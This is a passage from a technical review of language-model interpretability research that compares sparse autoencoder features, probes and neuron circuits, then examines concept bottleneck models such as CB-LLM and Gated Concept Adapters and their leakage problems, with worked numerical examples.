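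The table shows how many of each method's 20 hypotheses were statistically significant on new texts, followed by how well all 20 together predicted the outcome (R² for Yelp, AUROC for the others). The outcomes were which of two headlines for the same article got more clicks, the star rating of a Yelp review, and the party of a speaker in the US Congress.

| Method | Headlines | Yelp | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
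| HypotheSAEs | 15 / 0.69 | 15 / 0.76 | 15 / 0.70 |
| NLParam | 5 / 0.66 | 11 / 0.58 | 8 / 0.65 |
| BERTopic | 1 / 0.62 | 12 / 0.65 | 10 / 0.64 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 / 0.65 | 12 / 0.78 | 5 / 0.68 |

Of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs, 45 were significant, compared with 24 for the next best method. For example, headlines that mention surprise or shock got more clicks, and those that ask the reader a question got fewer. NLParam is the most interesting baseline because it trains a network with a small hidden layer to predict the outcome and has a language model describe that layer's neurons. HypoGeniC asks a language model for hypotheses directly, and BERTopic sorts the texts into topics.

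NLParam and HypoGeniC could use at most 20,000 training texts because they cost so much more to run, which put them at a disadvantage on Yelp and Congress. But they had all the training data for headlines, and the gap in the number of significant hypotheses was even wider there. Each hypothesis is weak on its own; the significant ones for headlines had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58, only a little better than guessing.

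### Simple probes do as well or better

Someone with labelled examples of a concept can find it without an SAE by training a probe directly on the model's activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 113 binary classification datasets, including ones that test whether a name belongs to a basketball player and whether a headline appeared on the front page.

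For each dataset, the researchers took the vector at the last token of each text, mostly in Gemma 2 9B, and ran it through an SAE. They kept the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the classes and trained an L1 probe on them. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers, including logistic regression, trained on the original vectors. To keep the comparison fair, they used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, first from the standard classifiers alone and then with the SAE probes added. With the SAE probes added, they selected one for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average AUROC on the test data fell slightly.

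The researchers expected SAEs to help most when the data are poor, since a probe that chooses among a few ready-made concepts is less likely to overfit. They tried as few as two training examples, classes split as unevenly as 5% to 95%, and training sets with up to half of the labels flipped at random. On average, the SAE probes gave no advantage in any of these conditions.

The SAE probes also tended to generalize worse to altered text. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", fit the texts people had looked at but was too broad, because the feature didn't activate on the French phrase at all.

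Some earlier studies found an advantage for SAEs, which Kantamneni and colleagues attribute partly to weak baselines. Their SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both used the last token. The share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each feature's highest activation over the whole text, but fell to 8.7% once the baseline could also combine information from all the tokens.

One result in favour of SAEs comes from a single feature that activates on ungrammatical sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues used it to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical in a well-known dataset, where about a quarter of the labels are wrong according to a majority vote of three language models. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature was right considerably more often than logistic regression, presumably because a classifier with one input can't learn the errors. However, logistic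 regression could still be used to find suspicious labels.

Three papers from 2026 mostly support these findings. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, probes on SAE features and probes on the original activations both scored 92.21% over eight datasets. A slower method that searches for the best combination of features for each text, rather than using one encoder pass, reached 92.38%. In *SynthSAEBench*, supervised probes had an average F1 of 0.974, and the best SAE about 0.88. Noisy labels can't explain the gap, because the benchmark uses artificial activations whose true features are known. *Shaped SAEs* introduces a design that beats older ones on a standard benchmark but is only marginally better on the 113 datasets.

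SAEs do better when the classifier can use only one unit, a test that is closer to the idea of a concept neuron. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), the best single SAE feature in Gemma 3 4B averaged 89.1% accuracy over four datasets. The best single item from a dictionary built without training from the model's raw dimensions averaged 83.7%. The 5.4-point advantage is real, but not large given that each layer needs its own trained SAE.

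### Known and unknown concepts

The main reply to these results is that they come from the wrong kind of test. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out that the unfavourable studies all begin with a concept that someone has already named. A reconstruction can't contain more information than the original vector, so a probe with enough labels can be expected to do at least as well on the original. They argue that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that nobody has named in advance, such as what makes people click on headlines.

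The same five researchers wrote the HypotheSAEs paper, their main example, so they aren't neutral. But the distinction is sensible, and others use SAEs this way. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* treats features as tags on texts and compares how often each tag appears in different models' output. One finding was that Grok 4 stated its assumptions more carefully than other leading models of its time.

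The reply still leaves no reason to prefer an SAE feature to a probe for a known concept such as "overpriced" when labelled reviews are available. It also leaves no reason to prefer SAE features for steering. *AxBench* (2025), as summarized by Peng and colleagues, found that asking the model to include a concept, or fine-tuning it to do so, worked better than raising the matching SAE feature. In another test, which Lamsiyah and colleagues reanalysed, researchers tried to control the language in which Llama 3.1 8B answers. Adding the average difference between languages to the residual stream scored 84.5, while steering with SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods worked on different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

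### Neurons and features in the same circuit

A probe on a whole activation vector is a strong competitor to SAE features, but it doesn't show how those features compare with individual neurons. Arora and colleagues compared the two directly in their study of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked how many neurons, or how many SAE features, the model needs to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". Such a set of units is called a circuit.

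Let m be the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues replaced the activation of every unit outside it with that unit's average and measured how much of m survived:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with every unit replaced) / (m in the full model − m with every unit replaced)

They also replaced only the circuit's units, leaving the rest of the model intact, to get a measure called completeness. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For example, say m is 4.0 in the full model and 0 with every unit replaced. If m is 3.6 with only the circuit intact and 0.4 with only the circuit replaced, then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

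Trying out hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one would take too long, so they estimated each neuron's importance from gradients. For a pair of sentences that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The parents" and "The parent", a neuron's score is

(a − a′) · ∂m/∂a

where a and a′ are its activations on the two sentences. If the activations are 2.0 and 0.5, and m rises by 0.3 per unit of activation, the score is 1.5 × 0.3, or 0.45.

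Arora and colleagues computed the gradient in two ways. The first was integrated gradients, the method also used for the task neurons, with ten steps. The second, RelP, needs only one step and gave better results. Before computing the gradient, RelP freezes the nonlinear parts of the network at their current values: the attention weights, the number each layer divides by to normalize its input, and the nonlinear function in each neuron's gate.

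After that, everything is linear except the product inside each gated neuron. If the two terms of the product are 2x and 3x, and x is 1, the product is 6 but its gradient is 12, so multiplying the gradient by x credits the input with twice what it contributed. RelP therefore halves the gradient at the product.

Arora and colleagues selected the highest-scoring units using 300 sentence pairs for each of four sentence types, and tested the circuits on 40 new pairs. Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features did when scored with integrated gradients, but the difference disappeared with RelP. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. (A neuron that matters at two tokens counts twice.) Neurons also came close to SAE features in two Gemma 2 models, where the published comparison used only integrated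 gradients.

This is good evidence that a small circuit doesn't require an SAE. Earlier researchers had reached the opposite conclusion partly because they used the MLP's output dimensions as their "neurons". Neurons also have practical advantages, since they cost nothing to train and leave no reconstruction error. (The SAE circuits could include an extra unit for whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct.)

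The main comparison in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* covers one grammatical rule in sentences built from templates, so the result is narrower than the title might suggest. The SAEs came from an existing public collection and were trained on layer outputs and the residual stream, so an SAE trained on the hidden neurons might have produced smaller circuits.

### From Dallas to Austin

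Arora and colleagues then looked for neurons that correspond to individual steps of reasoning. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model might first work out that the state is Texas and then that the capital is Austin. An earlier study by Anthropic had found features for both steps in a different model, using a method related to the SAE.

In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, the method picked out 257 neurons for this question. Arora and colleagues read Transluce's automatically generated descriptions of them, chose 23 neurons that seemed meaningful, and sorted these into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match Anthropic's, but this is less striking than Arora and colleagues suggest, because they picked the neurons by hand, knowing which groups to look for, and left out over 90% of the circuit.

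The steering results are more convincing. The researchers multiplied the activations of each group of neurons by a number between −4 and 4, and for every group except "state" this changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of some other state. This is expected if the model first maps the city to its state and then looks up the capital, but hard to explain if it simply associates Dallas with Austin. However, they chose the multiplier separately for each group, and a neuron at four times its usual value, or with its sign reversed, is well outside its normal range.

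They also tested one neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 questions of this kind. Its description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". On most of the questions, scaling the neuron to between zero and twice its normal activation changed the top answer from the capital to the state, as from "Austin" to "Texas". Huang and colleagues had found no task on which changing a single neuron in GPT-2 XL changed the answer. Because this neuron repeatedly changed the answer in the direction its description implies, without extreme values, this is one of the better-supported causal claims about a single neuron. The study doesn't report a comparison to scaling other neurons that are about as active, which would make the claim stronger.

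### Whether the neurons in a circuit have clear meanings

A small circuit can consist entirely of polysemantic neurons. A neuron that responds to plural subjects, chemical factories and train stations will look like a plural neuron in a grammar test, because only its response to plural subjects matters there. We therefore can't infer what each neuron means from how many neurons a behaviour needs.

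The descriptions of the neurons in the Dallas circuit are rather loose. Of the two "Dallas" neurons, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the three "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un".

The neurons for subject-verb agreement are even harder to interpret. Activations in Llama can be negative or positive, so each neuron has two automatic descriptions. The descriptions for the neuron that scored highest at the subject are the presence of "podem" (Portuguese for "they can") and direct references to objects or concepts, and neither mentions grammatical number. Arora and colleagues read the texts themselves and concluded that the neuron activates negatively on plural subjects in English and positively, though less consistently, on what look like plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese.

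Another neuron activates positively on "it" in English and negatively on assorted Russian nouns and pronouns. A reader who knows that the task is about singular and plural can find that theme in most of the five neurons analysed this way, but would have struggled to guess it from the descriptions. The difficulty may come partly from the descriptions rather than the neurons.

The comparison in Claude 3 Sonnet suggests that SAE features may be easier to describe than neurons, but some may not correspond to anything in the model. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. In late layers, a substantial fraction of the active features were near copies of single neurons, with input and output weights pointing in almost the same directions as the neuron's.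 The other features varied more between training runs, had changed less from their random starting values, and did not match how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input. Much of what transcoders reliably find in late layers therefore seems to be the model's own neurons. It is still unclear what the remaining features represent, and the model may well use structure that spans several neurons.

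*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) splits MLP activations into groups of neurons that tend to act together. The groups were about as easy to interpret as SAE features and steered the model better. Many neurons belonged to several groups. Broad groups represented general concepts, and additional neurons represented more specific ones. This suggests that a neuron can look polysemantic by itself and still contribute consistently to each concept it helps represent.

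## Concept bottleneck layers added to RoBERTa and Llama 3

Researchers worked out what the neurons and SAE features discussed so far respond to, and named them, only after training. In a concept bottleneck, researchers choose the concepts first and train one neuron for each. They don't have to search for the "overpriced" neuron, but they still have to test whether it responds to complaints about price.

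Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020, for classifying images. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, describe the design as two functions. An encoder g turns an input x into numbers between 0 and 1, one per concept, and a linear predictor f turns those numbers into a label:

y = f(g(x))

Suppose g fails to detect the striped chest in a photograph of a sparrow, so f predicts the wrong species. A user can set the "striped chest" value to 1, and f will recompute the label.

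*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) lists three ways to train g, which predicts the concepts, and f, which predicts the final output from them. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions. In joint training, both learn at once. Sequential and joint training are riskier because f can learn to use information in g's outputs other than the concepts.

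Two papers applied concept bottlenecks to text in 2023. *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, by Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, introduced Text Bottleneck Models, in which a language model generates the concepts and assigns each text a value for each one. Because these values come from the language model's output, there are no concept neurons, and only the final linear layer needs training. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, by Tan, Cheng and colleagues, trained concept units on top of models such as BERT. One of its concepts for restaurant reviews is "Food", which can be positive, negative or unknown. Its framework, C3M, combines concepts that people annotated with others that ChatGPT suggested and labelled.

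Labelling every text for every concept is expensive. A dataset with 560,000 texts and 476 concepts needs over 266 million labels. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) found a much cheaper way to get these labels and called the resulting models CB-LLMs.

### From a restaurant review to a prediction

For classification, Sun and colleagues mainly used RoBERTa's base version. Building the model takes five steps.

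The first step is to list the concepts. The researchers asked ChatGPT once for each class, such as negative Yelp reviews, to list its common features, and gave it four handwritten examples. One of these examples was "overpriced", so the researchers themselves named the best-known neuron in the study. The Yelp lists contain 248 concepts in total.

The second step scores each text x for each concept c:

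S(x, c) = E(x) · E(c)

Here E is a sentence-embedding model, which turns text into a vector, and the dot is the dot product. Texts with similar meanings get high scores. The model has to process each text and each concept only once, which took 1.6 hours for the 560,000 Yelp training reviews. Llama 3 8B took about eight hours to label 1,000 of them.

In the third step, Sun and colleagues correct the scores using the class labels. The corrected score S′(x, c) equals S(x, c) if S(x, c) is positive and c came from the list for x's class, and is zero otherwise.

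The fourth step trains the bottleneck layer. RoBERTa turns the text into a vector of 768 numbers, and the new layer turns that vector into one activation per concept. Training adjusts the weights of both to maximize the average of

sim(A(x), S′(x))

where A(x) is the list of activations and S′(x) the list of corrected scores. The function sim is a cosine similarity that cubes the values first, so the strongest concepts count most.

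The fifth step sets negative activations to zero and trains a linear classifier on the rest, by minimizing

prediction error + λ·(α·Σ|W| + (1 − α)·½·ΣW²)

where W stands for the classifier's weights. This is the elastic net again. With α at 0.99 it is nearly a pure L1 penalty, so many weights go to zero. A neuron's contribution to a class is its activation multiplied by its weight for that class.

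*Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (Sun, Oikarinen and Weng, 2024), an earlier version of the study, includes a Yelp review that shows how this works. The reviewer calls the prices ridiculous but loved the lobster tails, except for the excess filling. The table follows this review through the model, using invented numbers and four of the concepts. The corrected scores are those the review would have as a training example labelled negative. Each weight is the concept's weight for "negative" minus its weight for "positive".

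| Concept | Class list | Score | Corrected score | Activation after training | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overpriced | Negative | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.20 |
| Unappetizing food | Negative | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Amazing flavors | Positive | 0.35 | 0 | 0.3 | −1.6 | −0.48 |
| Generous portion sizes | Positive | 0.25 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.5 | −0.30 |

The contributions add up to 0.57, so the prediction is "negative". Without the "Overpriced" neuron, they add up to −0.63, and the prediction becomes "positive". The real model changed its prediction in the same way, and "Amazing flavors" and "Generous portion sizes" now contributed the most.

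### Accuracy with and without the correction

The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the third row, Sun and colleagues reimplemented the two earlier text methods, using concept labels from Llama 3 8B for 1,000 texts per dataset.

| Model | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without correction | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| CB-LLM with correction | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
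| Earlier methods, reimplemented | 92.7 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa, no bottleneck | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |

With the correction, CB-LLM is about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa. In the earlier version of the study, it was slightly more accurate on SST-2. With GPT-2 in place of RoBERTa, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by up to 1.9 points.

Without the correction, accuracy is 3.6 points lower on average. Sun and colleagues write that even the uncorrected version significantly outperforms the earlier methods. With RoBERTa, however, it beats them only on AG News, by 0.4 points, and does worse on the other three datasets, even though the earlier methods had far fewer labelled texts.

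### Training targets that contain the answer

The correction is the weakest part of the method for interpretability. For a negative review, every non-zero target belongs to a concept from the negative list. A layer that reproduces this pattern has already classified the review, and the final classifier only has to detect which list is active. Training the layer on corrected scores is therefore largely the same as fine-tuning RoBERTa on the class labels, and it should reach about the same accuracy whether or not the neurons encode the concepts they are named after.

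Sun and colleagues present the correction step as a way to fix wrong concept scores, and it does remove some, such as a score for "Delicious food" on a review that only complains. But if the embedding model gives a complaint about a rude waiter a high score for "Overpriced", the error stays, because the review is negative and "Overpriced" is on the negative list. The correction also creates errors in mixed reviews. The writer of the lobster review liked the food, but the correction would set "Amazing flavors" to zero.

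To see how a neuron could end up tracking the class, suppose that half of the reviews are negative and that scores for "Overpriced" average 0.25 on negative reviews and 0.20 on positive ones, with a standard deviation of 0.08 in both groups. A neuron that outputs 1 for every negative review and 0 for every positive one has a correlation of only 0.30 with these scores. After the correction, the scores for positive reviews are all zero, and the same neuron's correlation rises to 0.91, so it would appear to encode "Overpriced" very well even though it doesn't respond to price.

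The real training objective compares all the activations for a text at once, so it also rewards the layer for ordering the concepts within a class correctly. This somewhat encourages each neuron to learn its own concept. The sparse classifier works against this because its L1 penalty favours the few neurons that predict the class best, and these may be the ones that follow the class most closely.

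Some of the published explanations seem to come from such neurons. Sun and colleagues list the five concepts that contributed most to the prediction for each of three randomly chosen Yelp reviews. One reviewer liked a restaurant's food and staff and had tried sushi there for the first time. The concepts listed for this review include "Responsive concierge service", "Engaging podcasts" and "Quick and easy setup". The last two also appear for a favourable review of a Cirque du Soleil show. The concepts listed for a complaint that a $25 haircut now cost $32 include "Excessive fees" and "No valet service" but not "Overpriced". In the earlier version of the study, the list for the sushi review had more sensible concepts, such as "Amazing flavors" and "Delicious food", alongside "Great warranty and support". Explanations may therefore vary a good deal between training runs.

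The strongest activations are more encouraging. The five texts that most activate the "Good breakfast options" neuron are all about breakfast, which would be very unlikely if the neuron responded only to positive reviews. The neuron for "Clever and unexpected humor", a concept from the positive list, activates most on a sentence that mocks a film's crude jokes. The most likely explanation is that these neurons respond to both their concept and the class, though nobody has measured how much each contributes.

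Researchers could test whether a neuron tracks its concept or only the class by holding the class fixed. People would mark which of a set of negative reviews complain about price, and researchers would calculate the "Overpriced" neuron's precision and coverage on those reviews alone. A neuron that tracks only the class would do little better than chance. Positive reviews that call a restaurant expensive but worth it would also be useful. Researchers could also shuffle the corrected scores among concepts from the same list, separately for each text, and train the model again. The targets would then still contain the class but no longer the concepts. If accuracy on Yelp stayed at 98%, that accuracy would not be evidence that the neurons had learned their concepts. Sun and colleagues report neither test.

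### What the human ratings measured

To evaluate the neurons, Sun and colleagues showed Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a concept and the five texts that most activated its neuron. The workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the texts matched the concept.

| Model | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM with correction | 3.47 | 4.33 | 4.53 | 4.13 | 4.12 |
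| Earlier methods, reimplemented | 3.47 | 2.67 | 2.73 | 2.13 | 2.75 |

CB-LLM's average is much higher, despite the tie on SST-2. However, the ratings cover only the five most active neurons for each dataset, 20 of 1,148 in total, and only three workers rated each neuron. The ratings also measure only precision, a weakness of such tests that Oikarinen and Weng, two of the CB-LLM researchers, pointed out a year later.

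CB-LLM's ratings are also less impressive than they look, because a neuron with no connection to its concept would score about 3. In the earlier version of the study, workers gave an average of 3.15 when the five texts were chosen at random and 4.03 when they were the texts that most activated the neuron. A larger round with ten neurons per dataset gave 3.08 and 3.92, so the real advantage is a little under one point. On SST-2, random texts scored 3.40 in one round and 3.03 in the other, so CB-LLM's 3.47 is poor. The earlier methods' 2.75 is below the random level, which suggests either that their neurons were very bad or that workers used the scale differently.

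A second task showed workers a prediction with five reasons from each model. They preferred CB-LLM's reasons in 50% of comparisons and the other model's in 29%, though the published shares add up to only 92%. In the earlier version, they also preferred reasons from a CB-LLM trained with the correction to reasons from one trained without it. But the correction makes it more likely that all five reasons fit the predicted class, and workers may have preferred them for that rather than for matching the text. "Engaging podcasts", for example, sounds like a reason to praise something even if the text isn't about podcasts.

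Bogani and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when they can see a bottleneck model's concepts. They had 363 people judge whether emails were fraudulent, some with help from a model that used six concepts, such as "time pressure". Accuracy was 76% without help, 81% with the model's label alone and 83% with the label and concepts. The difference between the last two was not significant. But the concepts did help some people notice the model's mistakes. On emails that the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

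### Removing "overpriced"

Sun and colleagues also tested removing a concept. They suggest that a user might want to ignore complaints about price because standards vary between people and places. Switching off the "Overpriced" neuron changed the prediction from negative to positive for 2,726 of the 38,000 Yelp test reviews. A separate language model judged that 2,162 of these (79%) strongly implied that something was overpriced. When they switched off "Unappetizing food" instead, 370 predictions changed, and 85% of those reviews strongly implied unappetizing food.

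Part of the causal claim is true by design. Because the final layer is linear, removing a neuron that counts towards "negative" must make every review that activates it score as more positive. It remains open whether the affected reviews have price in common, but the 79% is the study's best evidence that the neuron does what its name suggests.

Sun and colleagues don't report what share of all negative reviews the same judge would call overpriced, and how good this result is depends on that share. If it is 30%, the neuron clearly responds to price, but if it is 75%, a neuron that only tracked the negative class could have produced nearly the same result. Another useful control would be to remove a different neuron from the negative list that contributes about as much, and see how many of the reviews whose predicted class changes are about price.

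### Generating text with Llama 3

A bottleneck is harder to use for generating text, because a few hundred concepts cannot cover everything needed to choose the next word. So for Llama 3 8B, Sun and colleagues added a second layer beside the bottleneck, with neurons that have no assigned meaning. The two layers' outputs together determine the probability of each token. The named concepts were the labels of the four datasets, such as world, sport, business and technology news for AG News, so in this experiment the bottleneck neurons were meant to track the class.

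The extra layer gives the model a way around the bottleneck. If the unnamed neurons also contain the topic, the final layer can ignore the named ones, and changing those will do nothing. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the concept from the unnamed neurons, while training those neurons to make it fail. With p₁, p₂ and so on as the classifier's probabilities for the concepts, the unnamed layer learns to minimize

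Σ p · log p

With two concepts, this term is −0.33 when the classifier is 90% sure of one of them, and −0.69, its minimum, when the classifier gives each 50%. The complete loss adds this term to the classifier's error, the errors in predicting concepts and the next token, and an elastic net penalty on the weights between the named neurons and the tokens. The classifier is no longer needed after training.

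To test steering, they set one named neuron to 100 and the others to zero, then had the model generate 100 tokens without a prompt. They used a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier to test whether the text belonged to the chosen class. The table gives the share of texts that did, and the share expected by chance if all classes were equally common.

| Model | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
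| With adversarial training | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Without adversarial training | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Without adversarial training, steering succeeded at near the chance rate on SST-2 and at two to three times the chance rate on AG News and DBpedia. Sun and colleagues describe it as close to random, which is fair only for SST-2. Adversarial training still greatly improved steering, especially on DBpedia.

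Adversarial training made almost no difference to detection. On DBpedia, the most active named neuron matched the text's label 99.2% of the time with adversarial training and 99.3% without it, and the gap was at most 0.4 points on any dataset. This clearly shows that a neuron can detect a concept almost perfectly while having little control over the output.

The steering result is limited because a value of 100 may be far above anything the neuron normally produces. The adversarial classifier is linear, so its failure doesn't prove that the information is gone from the unnamed neurons. A stronger test would be to train a new, nonlinear classifier on those neurons after the model is finished.

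The bottleneck makes generated text somewhat less fluent on some datasets. Sun and colleagues had the original Llama 3 8B calculate the text's perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable. On Yelp, perplexity was 13.0 with the bottleneck and 6.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned model. On SST-2, it was 116 with the bottleneck and 85 without it. The bottleneck model did slightly better on DBpedia. They regard these differences as unimportant because ungrammatical text has a perplexity of around 500, but a doubling on Yelp is hard to dismiss entirely.

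They also built a chatbot with four named neurons, two that detect whether a request is harmless or harmful and two that control whether the reply is harmless or toxic. Detection was 99.96% accurate and steering worked 91% of the time. Anyone who can set the neurons can also use them to make the chatbot toxic.

These generators have 2 to 14 named concepts. The model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which the next section covers, has over 100,000.

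### Leakage and incomplete lists of concepts

A concept neuron that also carries information about the class is an example of leakage, a known problem with bottleneck models. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bird that has no grey breast. A person asked about the breast would answer 0, but a model might output 0.2 because the bird has a grey head. The predictor can then use the 0.2 to help identify the species, although that value has nothing to do with the breast.

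*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage as how much more information the predicted concepts contain about the label than the true concepts do. An ordinary bottleneck model trained on images scored 0.052, and two designs that represent concepts more flexibly scored 0.098 and 0.108. A fourth model scored only 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so a low score doesn't guarantee that a model uses its concepts to predict the label.

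*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test for leakage that would suit CB-LLM. The test sorts the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, starting with the weakest. It then trains one classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on their predicted values, and compares the F1 scores. Very few Yelp reviews mention podcasts, so knowing whether a review praises one should hardly help to predict its sentiment. If the "Engaging podcasts" neuron predicts sentiment well, the extra accuracy must come from leakage. CB-LLM's correction step deliberately puts the class into the targets, whereas leakage in most bottleneck models is an accident of training.

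Leakage tends to be worse when the list of concepts leaves out something needed to predict the label. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) found more leakage with incomplete lists in 14 of 15 groups of models. A linear final layer, which CB-LLM also has, can have the same effect. If the label depends on a combination of concepts that a linear layer can't express, the concept neurons may learn to contain the missing information. This increased leakage in seven of nine groups.

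One remedy is to round each predicted concept to 0 or 1 before making the final prediction, as in the "hard" models described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). Rounding removes clues like the 0.2, but it doesn't help if the neuron responds to the wrong thing. An "Overpriced" neuron that is on for every negative review would still be on after rounding.

Another remedy is to improve the list of concepts. In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues start with a small language model's suggestions and keep adding concepts that are both important to the task and easy to identify. Feng and colleagues use a much shorter list, often about five concepts, and repeatedly try to improve it by dropping one concept, having a language model propose replacements after seeing part of the data, and using the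 rest to decide whether to accept one. A language model then answers a yes-or-no question about each text, so the concept values have a clear meaning, but this brings back the labelling cost that CB-LLM avoids.

Some researchers consider leakage acceptable under certain conditions, as the titles of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) and *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) indicate. Leakage can make up for concepts missing from the list, but it is harder to accept when people take the neurons' names as the reasons for a decision.

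### Gated Concept Adapters

In November 2026, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, took a different approach, with no list of concepts and no concept labels. Their method, GCA, attaches a small network to several layers of a model. At each token, this network computes a list of concept values c and multiplies each value by its own gate, a number between 0 and 1:

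σ((Mc + b)/τ) · c

M and b are learned weights, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and τ controls how sharply the gates open and close. The method then takes a weighted average over the tokens and another over the layers, and a linear classifier makes the prediction. A concept's support for a label is the layer's weight times the concept's value times the classifier's weight. If these are 0.4, 1.5 and 0.8, the support is 0.48.

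Training uses the task's labels, along with penalties that push the model to use few concepts for each text and to make different concepts carry different information. Afterwards, two language models propose names for each concept based on the phrases that activate it most strongly, and a third picks one. These names raise the same doubts as GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons, and Ranjbar and colleagues acknowledge that some are vague or misleading. But no target ties a named concept to one class.

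The table compares GCA with CB-LLM on AG News. Purity measures how closely each concept is tied to a single news topic, and redundancy is the average strength of correlation between concepts. The ablation gap is how much more the predicted topic's probability falls after removing the concepts that support it most than after removing the same number at random.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Purity | Redundancy | Ablation gap |
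|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 94.8 | – | – | – |
| CB-LLM (one run) | 94.5 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| GCA, trained together with RoBERTa | 94.4 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| GCA, added to a fine-tuned RoBERTa | 95.1 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| GCA without the penalties | 94.1 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

All the models are about equally accurate. CB-LLM has much higher purity, as expected, because its correction step sets every concept to zero outside its own class. This higher purity is no reason to prefer CB-LLM. It also doesn't prove that the neurons fail to encode their concepts, since a concept such as "team rankings and standings" belongs almost entirely to sports news.

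The ablation gap shows that the classifier relies on the selected concepts, but Ranjbar and colleagues note that it doesn't show what those concepts mean. Some gap is nearly inevitable, since the method picks concepts by how much they add to the prediction and then removes them. The penalties don't always widen the gap. On GoEmotions, a set of comments labelled with 28 emotion categories, it was 0.28 with the penalties and 0.37 without them.

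GCA reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. On GoEmotions, the average F1 over all labels was 0.523 for fine-tuned RoBERTa and 0.459 for RoBERTa trained together with GCA, with the largest losses on rare emotions. Adding GCA to an already fine-tuned and frozen RoBERTa gave a score of 0.509. When ModernBERT, a newer model, was used to detect toxic comments, the drop was small, with an F1 of 0.708 with GCA and 0.716 without it.

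Concepts with unreliable names also had a practical use in the toxicity model. To make the toxicity score depend less on mentions of identity groups, Ranjbar and colleagues froze the trained model and learned only a small adjustment to each concept's influence and a correction to each label's baseline. The adjustments didn't use the concepts' names. Swapping one identity term for another then changed the score by 0.24 on average, down from 0.45, while F1 fell from 0.708 to 0.698.

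In a harder task, Qwen had to fill in a missing verb from its whole vocabulary. For auxiliary verbs such as "is" or "have", it was right 65.6% of the time with GCA and 64.3% without. For other verbs, adding GCA lowered accuracy from 43.4% to 38.8%, so the 768 concept values seem to have preserved grammar better than word choice.

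## Steerling-8B, a model trained with named concepts from the start

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a model of about 8 billion parameters, in February 2026. The company chose the concepts first and trained the whole model from scratch with a concept layer in place, whereas Sun and colleagues added their concept bottlenecks to models that other people had already trained. Guide Labs also ran nearly all the published tests of Steerling-8B, so most of the results below are its own.

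Steerling is a diffusion language model. During training, it fills in randomly hidden tokens. To generate text, it starts with 64 blank tokens and fills them in one at a time, beginning with whichever it is most confident about, then moves on to the next 64. The concept layer doesn't depend on diffusion, and Guide Labs has also added it to smaller models that generate text from left to right.

### Rebuilding the hidden state

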